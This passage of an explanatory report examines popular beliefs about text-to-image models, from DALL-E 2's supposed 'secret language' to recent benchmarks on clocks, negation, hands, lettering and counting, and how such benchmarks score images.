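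Seven weeks before the sign test, a different claim about DALL-E 2 had spread on Twitter. Giannis Daras, a PhD student at the University of Texas at Austin, announced that the model had a "secret language". Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, describe how to look for its words:

1. Ask for a picture that should contain writing, such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles."
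2. Copy the gibberish that appears in the picture.
3. Use the gibberish as a new prompt and look at the results.

The table lists their main examples, plus "tiboer", which Daras added on Twitter during the argument that followed.

| Gibberish | Picture it came from | Claimed meaning | Reported reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicootes | Farmers talking about vegetables | Vegetables | Not given |
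| Apoploe vesrreaitais | Farmers talking about vegetables | Birds | High, but sometimes flying insects in other styles |
| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Farmers, on another attempt | Bugs or pests | About half the images |
| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea | Whales talking about food | Seafood | Not given |
| tiboer | Men talking about soccer | Sports | About 4 in 10 images |

Daras and Dimakis also combined two of the phrases to ask for birds eating bugs, and some of the resulting images showed this.

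It was easy to find meaning in these results. The farmers were supposed to be talking about vegetables, but one of their phrases produced images of birds. Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfere with their vegetables. Under such a loose interpretation, images of tractors or rain could also have counted as a success.

The researchers acknowledged that the method doesn't always work, that they had selected among the pieces of text, and that finding reliable phrases takes "a lot of experimentation". But they didn't report how many phrases they had tried, so readers can't tell whether the successes were more common than expected by chance.

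Felton (2022), in *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*, reports that Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst at the non-profit 80,000 Hours, tried to reproduce some of the results. He repeated the prompt about whales and, after a few images without legible text, got "Evve waeles". Hilton thought this was either nonsense or a corruption of "whales", and that Daras had been lucky to get a phrase that produced images of food.

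Hilton also added "3d render" to the phrase for bugs and got "sea-related things" (Sankaran, 2022, *Image-generating AI could be creating its own strange ‘secret language,’ research suggests*). If the phrase means "bugs", it should still produce bugs in a different style of picture. But Hilton found that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds every time, and agreed that there was "for sure something to this".

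Daras answered the charge that the results were luck by citing "tiboer", a nonsense word that produced sports in four images out of ten. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often other nonsense words produce sports. It is impressive if they almost never do, but means very little if they do so in three images out of ten.

Both sides agreed that one strange phrase reliably produced birds, but they disagreed about whether the writing in DALL-E 2's pictures meant anything. Daras and Dimakis suspected that CLIP converts the phrase into numbers close to those for "bird". This could well be right, but it could be just as true of a phrase typed at random, so it doesn't imply that DALL-E 2 was writing about birds in the farmers' subtitles.

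The AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) made a similar point. He accepted that the phrase produced birds but called its connection to the writing in the pictures "spurious". DALL-E 2 was piecing together letters and parts of letters that looked somewhat like the requested text, and it produced different "secret words" each time.

Another explanation is that the phrases contain pieces of real words. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* explains that DALL-E 2 broke a prompt into tokens, which are often fragments of words, so an unfamiliar string could contain familiar parts. "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name for a family of birds. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* quotes Hilton suggesting something similar, though Hilton's best guess was chance. The fragments may not explain everything, since removing single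 letters from the phrases seemed to change the pictures in very specific ways.

### Testing the word fragments

A later experiment tested whether the parts of a nonsense word matter. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) discusses "Crungus", a made-up word that became popular in 2022 because image generators kept turning it into similar-looking creatures. Fraser suggested that the word borrows from "crush", "fungus" and "dungeon".

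To test the idea, Fraser built 200 nonsense words from groups of letters that English speakers associate with certain meanings, such as "cr-" with breaking and "-oid" with robots. For comparison, Fraser added 100 random but pronounceable strings, 50 strings of consonants and four known words, including "Crungus". Stable Diffusion 1.5, which also uses CLIP, made 16 pictures from each.

Fraser then found the most similar picture to each one among all the others. A string's score is the share of its 16 pictures whose closest match came from the same string. The average score was 0.371 for the specially built words, 0.209 for the random pronounceable strings and 0.141 for the consonants.

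The built words did better, but their resemblance to real words may explain much of the gap. Seven built words scored a perfect 1, and Fraser disqualified four of these for resembling existing words or names. Fraser excluded "crashor" because it contains "crash", but kept "crashax" and also "broomix", which contains "broom". A consistent rule would leave only "snudgeoid", which produced robots. The method for generating the 200 words could also put "skunk", "drunk" or "gloom" inside a longer string, and Fraser's dictionary check removed a string only if the entire string was a word.

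The results for random strings reveal more about the hidden vocabulary. If the prompt had no effect, a picture's closest match would come from the same string only about 0.3% of the time, because only 15 of the other 5,663 pictures were made from that string. Even the consonant strings averaged far more than that. Most random strings scored close to zero, but a few were very consistent, so a person who tries enough gibberish will probably find some that behaves like a word. Two random strings got perfect scores, and both turned out to be real words. "Gopis" are milkmaids in Hindu tradition, and "coxen" is part of the name of an Australian parrot.

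### Pictures for words the model doesn't know

Even when a word produces the same picture every time, the model may not associate the picture with that word in particular. Image generators nearly always return something, and a model given an unfamiliar prompt may produce a default image that it also produces for many other prompts.

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* tested Midjourney with 130 prompts using terms it was unlikely to have learned, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. The 520 resulting images included ten recurring pictures. One, which the researchers named "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The Tagalog word "pagpag", which refers to a dish made from scavenged leftovers, could produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

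A user who tried only one of these prompts could easily find a meaning in the result. The researchers give the example of "modernika", whose picture could pass for a fantasy character of that name. People also bring their own associations to made-up words. *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024) cites psychological studies in which the meanings people gave such words were fairly predictable. If a user already feels that "Crungus" sounds like a monster, a picture of a monster will seem right.

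However, the ten default images depend partly on the seed. The researchers used a single seed for all 130 prompts, which would make the pictures more alike. When they changed the seed, the same prompt gave different default images that shared only some features.

They then looked for default images in ordinary use, where seeds vary. They collected 189,432 short prompts posted in Midjourney's Discord channels from July 2022 to March 2025, and the 757,728 images those prompts produced. A program grouped images that looked alike, then discarded groups whose prompts shared a word too often or were too close in meaning. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, a little under 5% of the total. The ten pictures from the first experiment were not among them, but some of the same themes were, such as portraits and dreamlike scenes.

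This is good evidence that unrelated prompts can lead to very similar pictures, but the 5% does not estimate how often Midjourney fails to recognise a prompt. The sample contains only prompts of up to 25 characters, and the researchers chose their cut-offs after inspecting many possible groupings. Some of the matches may also be reasonable, since a portrait is a sensible response to two invented names even if they have nothing in common as words.

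In longer prompts, an unknown word is even harder to notice, because the model tends to draw the words it knows and ignore the rest. To test how people react to this, the researchers asked 48 people to rate their satisfaction with four images on a scale from 1 to 7. For one image, participants saw a prompt asking for a woman with a black raven on her head, but the researchers had secretly replaced "raven" with the nonsense word "Greagoft" before generating the image.

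The image looked almost as if it could contain a raven, and its average rating was 4.9, compared with 4.6 for an image Midjourney made from exactly the prompt shown. So people can be quite happy with a picture even when the model never received one of the main words. They were much less satisfied when the mismatch was obvious. An image made without the requested "leaves and flowers" scored 2.6, and a default image for an unknown prompt scored 2.4. Because there was only one image of each kind, the ratings may partly reflect how attractive the pictures were.

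Birds were among the most common subjects in Midjourney's default images. DALL-E 2 is a different model, but it might also have had subjects it produced often. Typing 20 unrelated nonsense phrases into it in 2022 would have shown whether it produced birds specifically for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" or frequently for gibberish in general.

### Users as auditors

Researchers have begun to build tools that encourage users to make such comparisons, mostly to find bias. This kind of testing is called auditing. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 university students audit Stable Diffusion with a tool that shows the results of two prompts side by side. The students submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts.

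One student thought the images for "Pakistani people" looked fine until they appeared next to those for "Indian people", which were noticeably better. The student needed both sets to find this difference. But each prompt produced only a handful of images, so the next step would be to run both prompts again.

Deng and colleagues asked 84 other people to check the reports. On average, about 80% of them said they could understand why the reporter found the images harmful. That is useful for a company deciding which complaints to investigate. But the checkers didn't rerun the prompts, so they could agree that a biased picture was harmful without knowing whether the model usually produces it.

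The students also tended to focus on the same topics. Of the 205 tags they used to record who might be affected, 37% were about race and 32% about gender. Some said that a display of neglected topics prompted them to try something else.

Even experienced auditors often work informally. Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of them for *Vipera*. The auditors most commonly reviewed about ten images at a time and often relied on intuition, though one described a much more systematic audit, with about 30 images for each of ten occupations. The researchers then built a tool that charts what appears across a large set of images and suggests further things to check. In a study with 24 people, the charts and suggestions led participants to examine more prompts and images and consider more kinds of problems.

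Comparing models can also help. In a preliminary study with five people, *MIRAGE* (Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that participants who compared several image generators noticed details about harmful biases that they had missed when looking at only one.

These audits can reveal a pattern in the images, but usually not its source. If few of the doctors pictured are women, the cause could be the training data, a filter or a rewritten prompt, and each would need a different remedy.

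### Why the sign test was stronger

The sign test could identify the source because it started from a specific idea about the hidden step. If OpenAI was adding words about race and gender to the end of prompts, those words should appear on an unfinished sign. Signs reading "PIZZA" or "HELLO" would not have fitted that idea. Daras and Dimakis did not predict what their farmers' gibberish would produce, and found a connection after seeing the birds.

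The result also needed very little interpretation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that such a word appears on one sign in ten if the company is adding words, but on only one in a thousand if it isn't. A single sign reading "FEMALE" then multiplies the odds that the company is adding words by 100. The sign would be much weaker evidence if the person who posted it had gone through a thousand signs to find it. This calculation is hard even to start for the whales, because people can disagree about whether a picture counts as "food" and nobody knew how often gibberish produces such pictures.

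Selective posting became a less plausible explanation for the signs as more people got the same kind of result. Baio wrote "spells", while Zhang wrote "says" and changed the style of the picture. Others shared similar examples within about a week. Hilton repeated the whale prompt exactly and got a different phrase. They all needed access to DALL-E 2, which was still restricted. New Scientist asked OpenAI for access to run its own tests, but the company declined.

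## Do current models still fail the best-known tests?

Repeating someone else's test is much easier now than in 2022, when few people could use DALL-E 2. Researchers have rerun several famous prompts, some on dozens of models, so we can check whether what users say about image generators is still true.

An ideal study would have people predict how often a particular model will get each of 20 prompts right, then run the prompts and compare the results with the predictions. No published study seems to have done this for image generators. The closest is *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which argues that people's ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. In its image task, people tried to reproduce a target picture using a chatbot, and rated their confidence before and after. But confidence in copying a picture doesn't show whether people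 think the model can do specific things, such as draw hands.

Interviews don't fill the gap, because people often explain failures in ways that nobody could score. "It's all about the prompt," one participant told Liu and colleagues. The comparison therefore has to set each common complaint against the newest relevant measurement. Many researchers test only models that anyone can download, so their results may not apply to ChatGPT or Gemini.

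### Clocks

Many users have noticed that generated clocks tend to show 10:10, even when the prompt gives another time. Watch advertisements have shown this time for decades, so 10:10 looks like a learned default, as the half-full wine glass does.

In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested 52 models in October on Magnific, a platform that sells access to many image generators. Each prompt asked for three identical wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks in a row. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the images. This shows a very strong default rather than a failure, since 10:10 is a valid answer to such a prompt.

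Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most recent models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. One version of the prompt gave the times in digits. Another described the position of the hands in words, for example by placing the hour hand of the 2:35 clock seven-twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3. A third added a simple drawing of the three dials to that description.

| What the prompt gave | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
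|---|---|---|
| No time | Not applicable | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Description and drawing | 75% | 2% |

The careful description did no better than the digits. It did 4 percentage points worse, which chance could explain (95% confidence interval from 10 points worse to 1 point better). This counts against the common advice to be more specific. In the 18 of 20 models that could accept a drawing, the drawing nearly doubled the share of fully correct images, from 38% with digits to 75%.

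The averages hide huge differences between models. This table shows nine of the 20, with nine images for each kind of prompt.

| Model | Clocks at 10:10 when no time was given (of 27) | Images fully right: digits | Words | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
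| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Krea 2 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two GPT 2.5 models drew every requested time. MAI Image 2.5, Flux.2 Max and Flux.2 Pro set every clock to 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, digits or a description. When the prompt gave the time in digits, 11 of the 20 models never got all three clocks right, while the best eight produced 59 of the 61 fully correct images. The 34% figure therefore describes hardly any individual model, and users of different products could truthfully disagree about whether AI can draw a clock showing a requested time.

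The individual clocks show the same split. With digits, 43% of them were right. If each clock had an independent 43% chance of being right, all three would be right in about 8% of images (0.43³). All three were right in 34% of images because the correct clocks came mostly from the same few models.

A strong 10:10 default doesn't reliably predict whether a model will fail to draw another time on request. Seedream 5 Pro nearly always drew 10:10 when the prompt left the time open, yet it followed the digits in all nine images. Ideogram 4.5 rarely drew 10:10 without being asked, but it never got all three clock times right from text.

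The promotional image from Mew Design, in which Nano Banana Pro had drawn a clock showing 11:15 beside a brimming wine glass, gave buyers little idea of what to expect. With digits, the model got all three clocks right in none of Cazzaniga's nine images, and in three of 18 on a second platform, Higgsfield. The advertisement may well be genuine, since drawing one clock correctly is easier than drawing three.

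The Higgsfield test covered 12 of the models and gave nearly the same results for them as Magnific did. All three clocks were right in 54% of images with digits (52% on Magnific), 50% with words (45%) and 81% with the drawing (80%). The failures are therefore probably not specific to one platform.

Two AI models read the clocks without being told which times Cazzaniga had requested. Their readings put 96% of the clocks in the main study in the same category, but nobody has yet checked a random sample of those readings by eye. Cazzaniga's standard was also fairly generous, allowing the minute hand to be up to five minutes off. When the tolerances were halved, the share of fully correct images fell to 19% for digits and 17% for words, but only to 69% for the drawing.

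We also can't be sure why the drawing worked. It shows the model the answer, but it also led some models to draw flatter, plainer dials, which may be easier to get right. The reason hardly matters to someone who just wants a clock showing 2:35. Attaching a quick sketch is one of the few workarounds with good evidence behind it.

In an earlier pilot, Cazzaniga found six images in which the requested time appeared as text on the dial while the hands stayed at 10:10. One model, Seedream 4 4K, printed 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20 in the watches' date windows. The prompt had clearly conveyed the time, so a user who blamed the error on a vague prompt would have been wrong.

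*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, November 2026) tested four older downloadable models: Flux.1, SDXL, and versions 2.1 and 3.5 of Stable Diffusion. The models placed both hands within 6 degrees of the right position on fewer than one clock in 100. This standard is much stricter than Cazzaniga's, since 6 degrees is one minute for the minute hand. Even so, the result is not far from that of randomly placed hands, which would meet the standard on about one clock in 1,000.

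The researchers then gave Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old model that had almost never drawn the right time, some extra training and fed it the angles of the hands as numbers rather than words. Between 63% and 78% of its clocks now met the same standard, depending on who or what read them. The same approach raised accuracy on fractions of round objects, such as part of a pizza, from roughly 20% to 89.5%. Users who say that such a model "can't draw" a particular time are right about the product they have, but that kind of network can learn to do it fairly reliably.

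### Unusual objects and body parts

Many people also believe that image generators can draw only normal things. The 17 requests that Davis used to test repeated corrections are a good check on this belief too. He and Gary Marcus first tried them on DALL-E 2 in 2022.

Given three tries at each request, ChatGPT failed 11 in November 2024 and four of the same 11 in July 2025. It also failed one new request that Davis had added. The table shows some of the results.

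| Request | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deer with two heads | Right on the first try | Right on the first try |
| Rabbit with four ears | Wrong three times | Right on the first try |
| Violin with strings but no bridge | Wrong three times | Right on the first try |
| Rabbit with human ears | Wrong three times | Right on the second try |
| Airplane with eagle's wings | Wrong three times | Wrong three times |

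Allowing three tries makes success more likely than allowing one, but Davis allowed three both times, so the rule doesn't explain the improvement. In July 2025, 11 of the 13 successes came on the first try.

Davis's notes from the 2024 run also suggest that the earlier failures came from a separate image model, and that the language model had apparently interpreted the request correctly. When he asked for a violin without a bridge, ChatGPT drew one with a bridge. He complained twice, and each time its text correctly described the strings lying flat against the body, but the new picture was almost identical to the first and still had a bridge. His notes label both runs "ChatGPT-4o", but the part that drew the pictures had changed. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was still using DALL-E 3 for images in January and February 2025.

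The four remaining failures were closer to success than the count suggests:

- **The airplane** had both eagle's wings and ordinary wings.
- **A bicycle with no wheels** still had a front wheel at first, but by the third try Davis's only complaint was about the chain.
- **A bicycle with orange pedals** failed because one pedal stayed hidden, though the original request didn't say that both had to be visible.
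- **A coffee cup with many holes** appeared full of coffee that should have been pouring out.

After the 2024 run, Davis noticed that he had never asked for a full cup, and that an empty one would have avoided the problem. The new request, for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned, seems harder than one for a rabbit with four ears. A bicycle is a familiar object, but its pedals have to be in the right positions for anyone to ride it.

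This is a small test with one judge and one conversation per request, so the difference between 11 failures and four is only a rough measure of progress. It is also more than a year old. The more recent results from Lei and colleagues suggest that strange scenes are still much harder for downloadable models than for closed ones.

Unusual body parts still cause trouble. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, published in October 2026, used an image model to change the number of legs on animals. The researchers rejected more than a third of the images in their counting set. Some of these were ambiguous or poor in quality rather than clearly wrong, so the true failure rate was probably lower, but users who request an unusual number of legs still need to check the result.

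### Leaving something out

Users often complain that image generators draw what they are told not to draw. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October with 4,800 prompts and 211,200 images.

The benchmark pairs each negative request with a positive one and compares the scores. A model that can't draw a red cup may also fail with "a non-red cup", but the second failure would be little evidence of a problem with negation. The pairs cover color, material, and the position, distance, depth and relative size of two objects, as in "the backpack is not above the parking meter". Every object in the prompt has to appear, so a model can't pass by leaving out the cup.

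The test covered ten models that anyone can download, plus a variant of one of them. The table shows how often the ten models succeeded when given one positive statement, one negated statement, or two of each together.

| Model | One positive | One negated | Two of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% | 5.2% |
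| BLIP3-o NEXT | 67.2% | 48.7% | 6.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 66.2% | 44.7% | 8.4% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 63.7% | 31.4% | 4.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% | 3.8% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% | 4.7% |
| HiDream-I1 | 54.8% | 43.9% | 4.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% | 0.5% |

Nine of the 11 versions did worse with the negated statement than with the positive one. The exceptions were Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its variant, which did so badly on positive statements that their scores had little room to fall. Janus-Pro-7B has the highest score for negation, but this doesn't necessarily mean it understands "not" better than the others. A model that follows the word "red" only loosely will produce many cups that aren't red, so some of its correct answers to "not red" will be accidental.

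Colour was the worst category. The models drew the requested colour 85.0% of the time but avoided a forbidden one only 31.3% of the time. A model that simply skipped the phrase "non-red" would probably pass more often than that, since a cup can be many other colours. Naming a colour seems to make it more likely to appear, as users say. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that they would need a third kind of prompt, one that mentions no colour, to confirm this.

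For 41.5% of the statements the models got wrong, the image showed exactly what the prompt ruled out (61% for colour). The other errors included missing objects, extra objects and positive requests the models didn't follow.

For distance, by contrast, negation lowered scores only slightly, from 45.8% when one object had to be near or far from another to 43.2% when it had to be "not near" or "not far". For depth, the models did slightly better with negation, mainly because the program counted "not in front of" as correct if two objects were about equally far away. That rule is reasonable but not very demanding.

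Every model scores low in the last column, only partly because of negation. Even with two positive statements, the best score was 50.1%. Users who put several conditions in one prompt will see many failures, even without negation.

Stable Diffusion 1.5's overall score rose only from 14.5% to 14.9% when the part that converts prompts into numbers was replaced with one trained to recognise negation. The two versions ran with slightly different settings, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that recognising negation better isn't enough to make a model leave something out.

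The benchmark tests properties and positions, while many real complaints are about whole objects, such as a street with no people. It also includes no closed models, which further limits what users can conclude from these results. ChatGPT drew a violin without a bridge in July 2025, so it could follow a request to leave something out, but one image isn't enough to estimate how often it succeeds.

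### Hands

Bad hands are probably the best-known failure, and some people still look for them as a sign that an image is fake. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares five labelled collections of faulty images. Hands are the most common problem in all five, and in one, 63% of the images are labelled "abnormal hand". But the images were chosen for their faults, so we can't tell from them how often a model draws a bad hand.

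*Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for human anatomy. The researchers wrote 500 prompts covering body parts, gestures, people touching themselves or objects, and whole bodies. Google's Gemini-3-Pro checked the resulting images and found at least one anatomical error in 87.3% of those from SDXL and 41.7% of those from FLUX.1-dev. After extra training on pairs of good and deliberately damaged images, the rate for FLUX.1-dev fell to 28.9%.

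Gemini-3-Pro agreed with people's judgements in 82% of cases, so these figures are approximate. Both models are also old by 2026 standards. Still, the claim that "AI can't draw hands" was already an exaggeration for FLUX.1-dev, which made no visible error in more than half of a deliberately difficult set of images.

Newer models still do poorly on anatomy. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in May, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. A judge model scored each image on 56 points, giving 0 for a clear defect, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent work. Anatomy had the lowest scores, and the best model averaged only 20.9 on it.

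If no image earned 100, an average of 20.9 would mean that about 35% of the images passed (20.9 ÷ 60), and if some did earn 100, even fewer passed. So the best of the 18 models had a clear defect in at least 65% of the images that the judge scored for anatomy.

That figure is surprisingly high, and the judge may be too strict. The researchers showed that it ranks models much as human experts do, but it could do that and still find far more faults than people would. The "anatomy" category also covers more than fingers.

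People have reached a similar conclusion about complicated pictures, though. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed 29 participants 600 images from Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX, and later discarded the answers of six who seemed unreliable. About half the images were of objects and scenes, and the other half were of people and hands. Most of the remaining participants saw no defect in 136 of the object and scene images (roughly 45%), but only 18 of the images of people and hands (roughly 6%) met the same standard.

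The prompts asked for several people or things interacting, and participants were told to inspect the images carefully. They could also report an unnatural, computer-generated look, which was a frequent complaint about Imagen. A simple portrait at normal size would surely do better than 6%. Hu and colleagues don't give the model versions, so some may have been out of date when the study appeared in August.

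None of these studies counted fingers in a current closed model. Hands and bodies probably still go wrong often in complicated scenes, so users are right to check them. But users who avoid hands altogether because they saw a six-fingered one in 2022 are likely missing out on pictures that a current model could draw.

### Lettering

The most outdated complaint about image generators is that they can't spell. It was fair in 2022, when DALL-E 2 could spell hardly anything. In October 2026, *UltraText Bench* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT Image 2 an overall score of 99.35 out of 100 for writing in English and Chinese, even on its "Low" setting. The model got full marks on all six measures in 83.6% of its images. The rest, about one in six, had at least one flaw, usually a small one judging by the average.

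Many of the other models did much worse on the hardest of the benchmark's three levels. GPT Image 2 is no longer OpenAI's newest image model.

Current models do less well on other tests. One widely used benchmark, CVTG-2K, has 2,000 prompts that each ask for two to five separate pieces of text in one image. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2 got about 90% of the words right, compared with 83% for Qwen-Image and 92% for the largest HiDream model. HiDream's developers ran this comparison. *LLaDA-Image* (September 2026) describes a fully open model that got 87.5% of the words right overall, with 89.2% for two pieces of text and 85.7% for five.

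A model that gets 90% of words right may seem less reliable to users than that score suggests. If mistakes were independent, a ten-word poster would come out perfect only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Mistakes probably cluster in the same images, though, so more posters would be perfect and the rest would have more mistakes.

Progress has still been fast. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey from April, cites an earlier test in which GPT-4o got 61% to 83% of words right and the open models got less than 3%. Results also depend on the language. In HiDream's comparison on longer texts, OpenAI's first GPT Image model scored 0.956 out of 1 in English but 0.619 in Chinese, while GPT Image 2 scored about 0.96 in both. Someone who tested the older model only in English would have missed most of its trouble with text.

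Models still struggle with long texts. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) found that errors got worse as texts got longer, with blurred letters, broken layouts and words that weren't in the request. A user who has seen a model render a shop sign perfectly can't infer that it will render a full page correctly.

*WeGenBench* (2026) warns that AI models used as judges can "imagine" that misspelled text is correct because they expect the right word, which makes accuracy scores look higher than they should be. Proofreading a poster before printing it is still a good idea, even if the model that made it scored 99.

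The belief also depends heavily on which model a user has tried. Li, Hu and colleagues scored 18 models on 56 points, and the models differed most on accurate text.

### Counting

Image generators give very different results for small and large numbers of objects, so "it can't count" is too broad. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested five downloadable models in November with prompts such as "a photo of twelve cream pitchers". People then counted the objects in 3,088 images without seeing the requested number.

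For each kind of object, they kept the starting noise the same and changed only the number in the prompt. This let them test whether a larger number produces more objects, even if the exact count is wrong. If the number doesn't affect how many objects a model draws, the prompt with the larger number should produce more objects about half the time.

For requests from two to eight objects, the larger number produced more objects in 80% to 99% of the pairs whose counts differed. All five models clearly responded to differences between small numbers, though this comparison doesn't show whether they always produced the exact number requested. The next table shows the results for larger numbers.

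| Model | Larger request gave more objects, 2 to 8 | Larger request gave more objects, 12 to 25 | Exactly right, 12 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium typically drew four to nine objects for any requested number from 12 to 30. FLUX.1-dev drew only one or two when the prompt asked for 30. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 [klein] usually missed the exact number too, but they drew more objects when the prompt asked for more. A user who asks each of these models for 20 pitchers will get the wrong number nearly every time, and won't be able to tell which models respond to the number requested.

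As with the clocks, a visual guide worked better than words alone. When the researchers hid a faint grid containing the right number of objects in the starting noise, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the correct number in 59% of images, up from 4%. Ordinary users can't do this in a chat window, but the result suggests that the main difficulty is getting the number word to control how many objects appear, rather than drawing many objects.

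Wadhwa and colleagues included five closed commercial systems in their August benchmark, which goes up to 100 objects. Their scoring gives partial credit, so a picture with 15 of 20 requested apples would score about 0.75. None of the five systems reached 0.75 on requests for 1 to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 on requests for 76 to 100.

These scores probably make the products look worse than they are in ordinary use. Half the prompts deliberately used words such as "blurry", "merged" or "cropped", which make objects harder to draw separately and to count. The OpenAI images also came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the current ChatGPT can draw seven apples. Above 50 objects, the people checking the images often disagreed about the count.

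The belief is therefore most outdated for small counts, at least for the models Yue and Vance tested. Users can reasonably ask for six apples and check the result, but getting 26 will probably take many tries or another method.

### Belief by belief

| Belief | When it was true | Latest result | Does it depend on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't set a clock | Older downloadable models, and ChatGPT in early tests in spring 2025 | Cazzaniga, October 2026: 34% of images fully right with digits | Very much: from none to all of a model's images |
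| It can't draw unusual objects | Often true of ChatGPT in November 2024 | Davis, July 2025: 13 of 17 requests right within three tries | Yes: closed models do better on strange scenes |
| It draws what you tell it to leave out | Still often true of downloadable models | Elfatairy and colleagues, October 2026: 29% to 55% right with one negated statement | Yes, but the study included no closed models |
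| It can't draw hands | Too strong even for FLUX.1-dev, but errors are still common in complicated scenes | Hu and colleagues, August 2026: about 6% of complicated images of people and hands free of defects | Yes: error rates for anatomy differ widely |
| It can't spell | DALL-E 2 in 2022, apart from a few familiar signs | *UltraText Bench*, October 2026: 84% of GPT Image 2's images flawless | Yes, especially for difficult text |
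| It can't count | Still mostly true above about ten | Yue and Vance, November 2026: 0% to 21% exactly right for 12 to 30 objects | Yes for large numbers; all five models followed small ones |

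## What limits do benchmarks find that popular tests miss?

Popular tests tend to show mistakes that anyone can see at a glance. Benchmarks can also cover failures that take longer to spot, such as an image that meets only five of a prompt's six conditions, because researchers write the prompts in advance and check every image. But the results depend on how they check, and each of the usual methods misses some failures.

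### How a benchmark scores an image

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a benchmark that scores images with an object detector, a program that finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each and names it. Its 553 prompts follow simple templates and ask for one or two kinds of object, sometimes with a number, a colour or a position. If the prompt asks for three apples, the scorer counts the boxes named "apple". For positions, it compares the centres of two boxes. For colours, it cuts out the object and uses CLIP to choose the best-fitting colour name. An image passes only if it matches everything in the prompt.

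This worked well in 2023, when the scorer agreed with people about 83% of the time and people agreed with each other 88% of the time. The scorer also gives a reason for each failure, such as a missing object or a wrong count. However, a detector can find only the kinds of object it was trained on, in this case 80 everyday ones. Ghosh and colleagues also found that theirs had trouble with overlapping objects, objects with holes, and clip art.

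Asking a judge model questions is more flexible, because a researcher can ask about almost anything visible. Some methods put the whole prompt into one question ("Does this image show…?") and use the judge's probability of answering "yes" as the score. Others split the prompt into parts and ask about each. Either way, the judge may overlook faults that nobody asked about. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) point out in *DynEval* that most such methods check whether the image matches the prompt but pay little attention to distorted objects. An image could therefore pass a test about the colour of a glove even if it shows a hand with six fingers.

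The wording of the question matters too. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that judge models were more likely to approve an image if they could see the prompt. Its method instead asks a question like "How many dogs are in this image?" and has a language model compare the answer with the prompt. On prompts that some image models got right and others got wrong, this method agreed with people only 67.4% of the time, though that was better than the 57.7% for the single-question method.

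The third method is to let people vote. Websites such as LMArena and Artificial Analysis show visitors two images made from the same prompt, hide the names of the models and ask which image is better. As Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GenArena*, the sites turn the votes into Elo ratings, a system that chess players also use. On the usual scale, the expected share of votes for model A against model B is

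1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

These rankings show which models people prefer, which is useful to someone choosing a product. They show little about what the models can't do, because one of the two images wins even if both show a clock with the wrong time, and an attractive image with a mistake can beat a plainer one that is correct.

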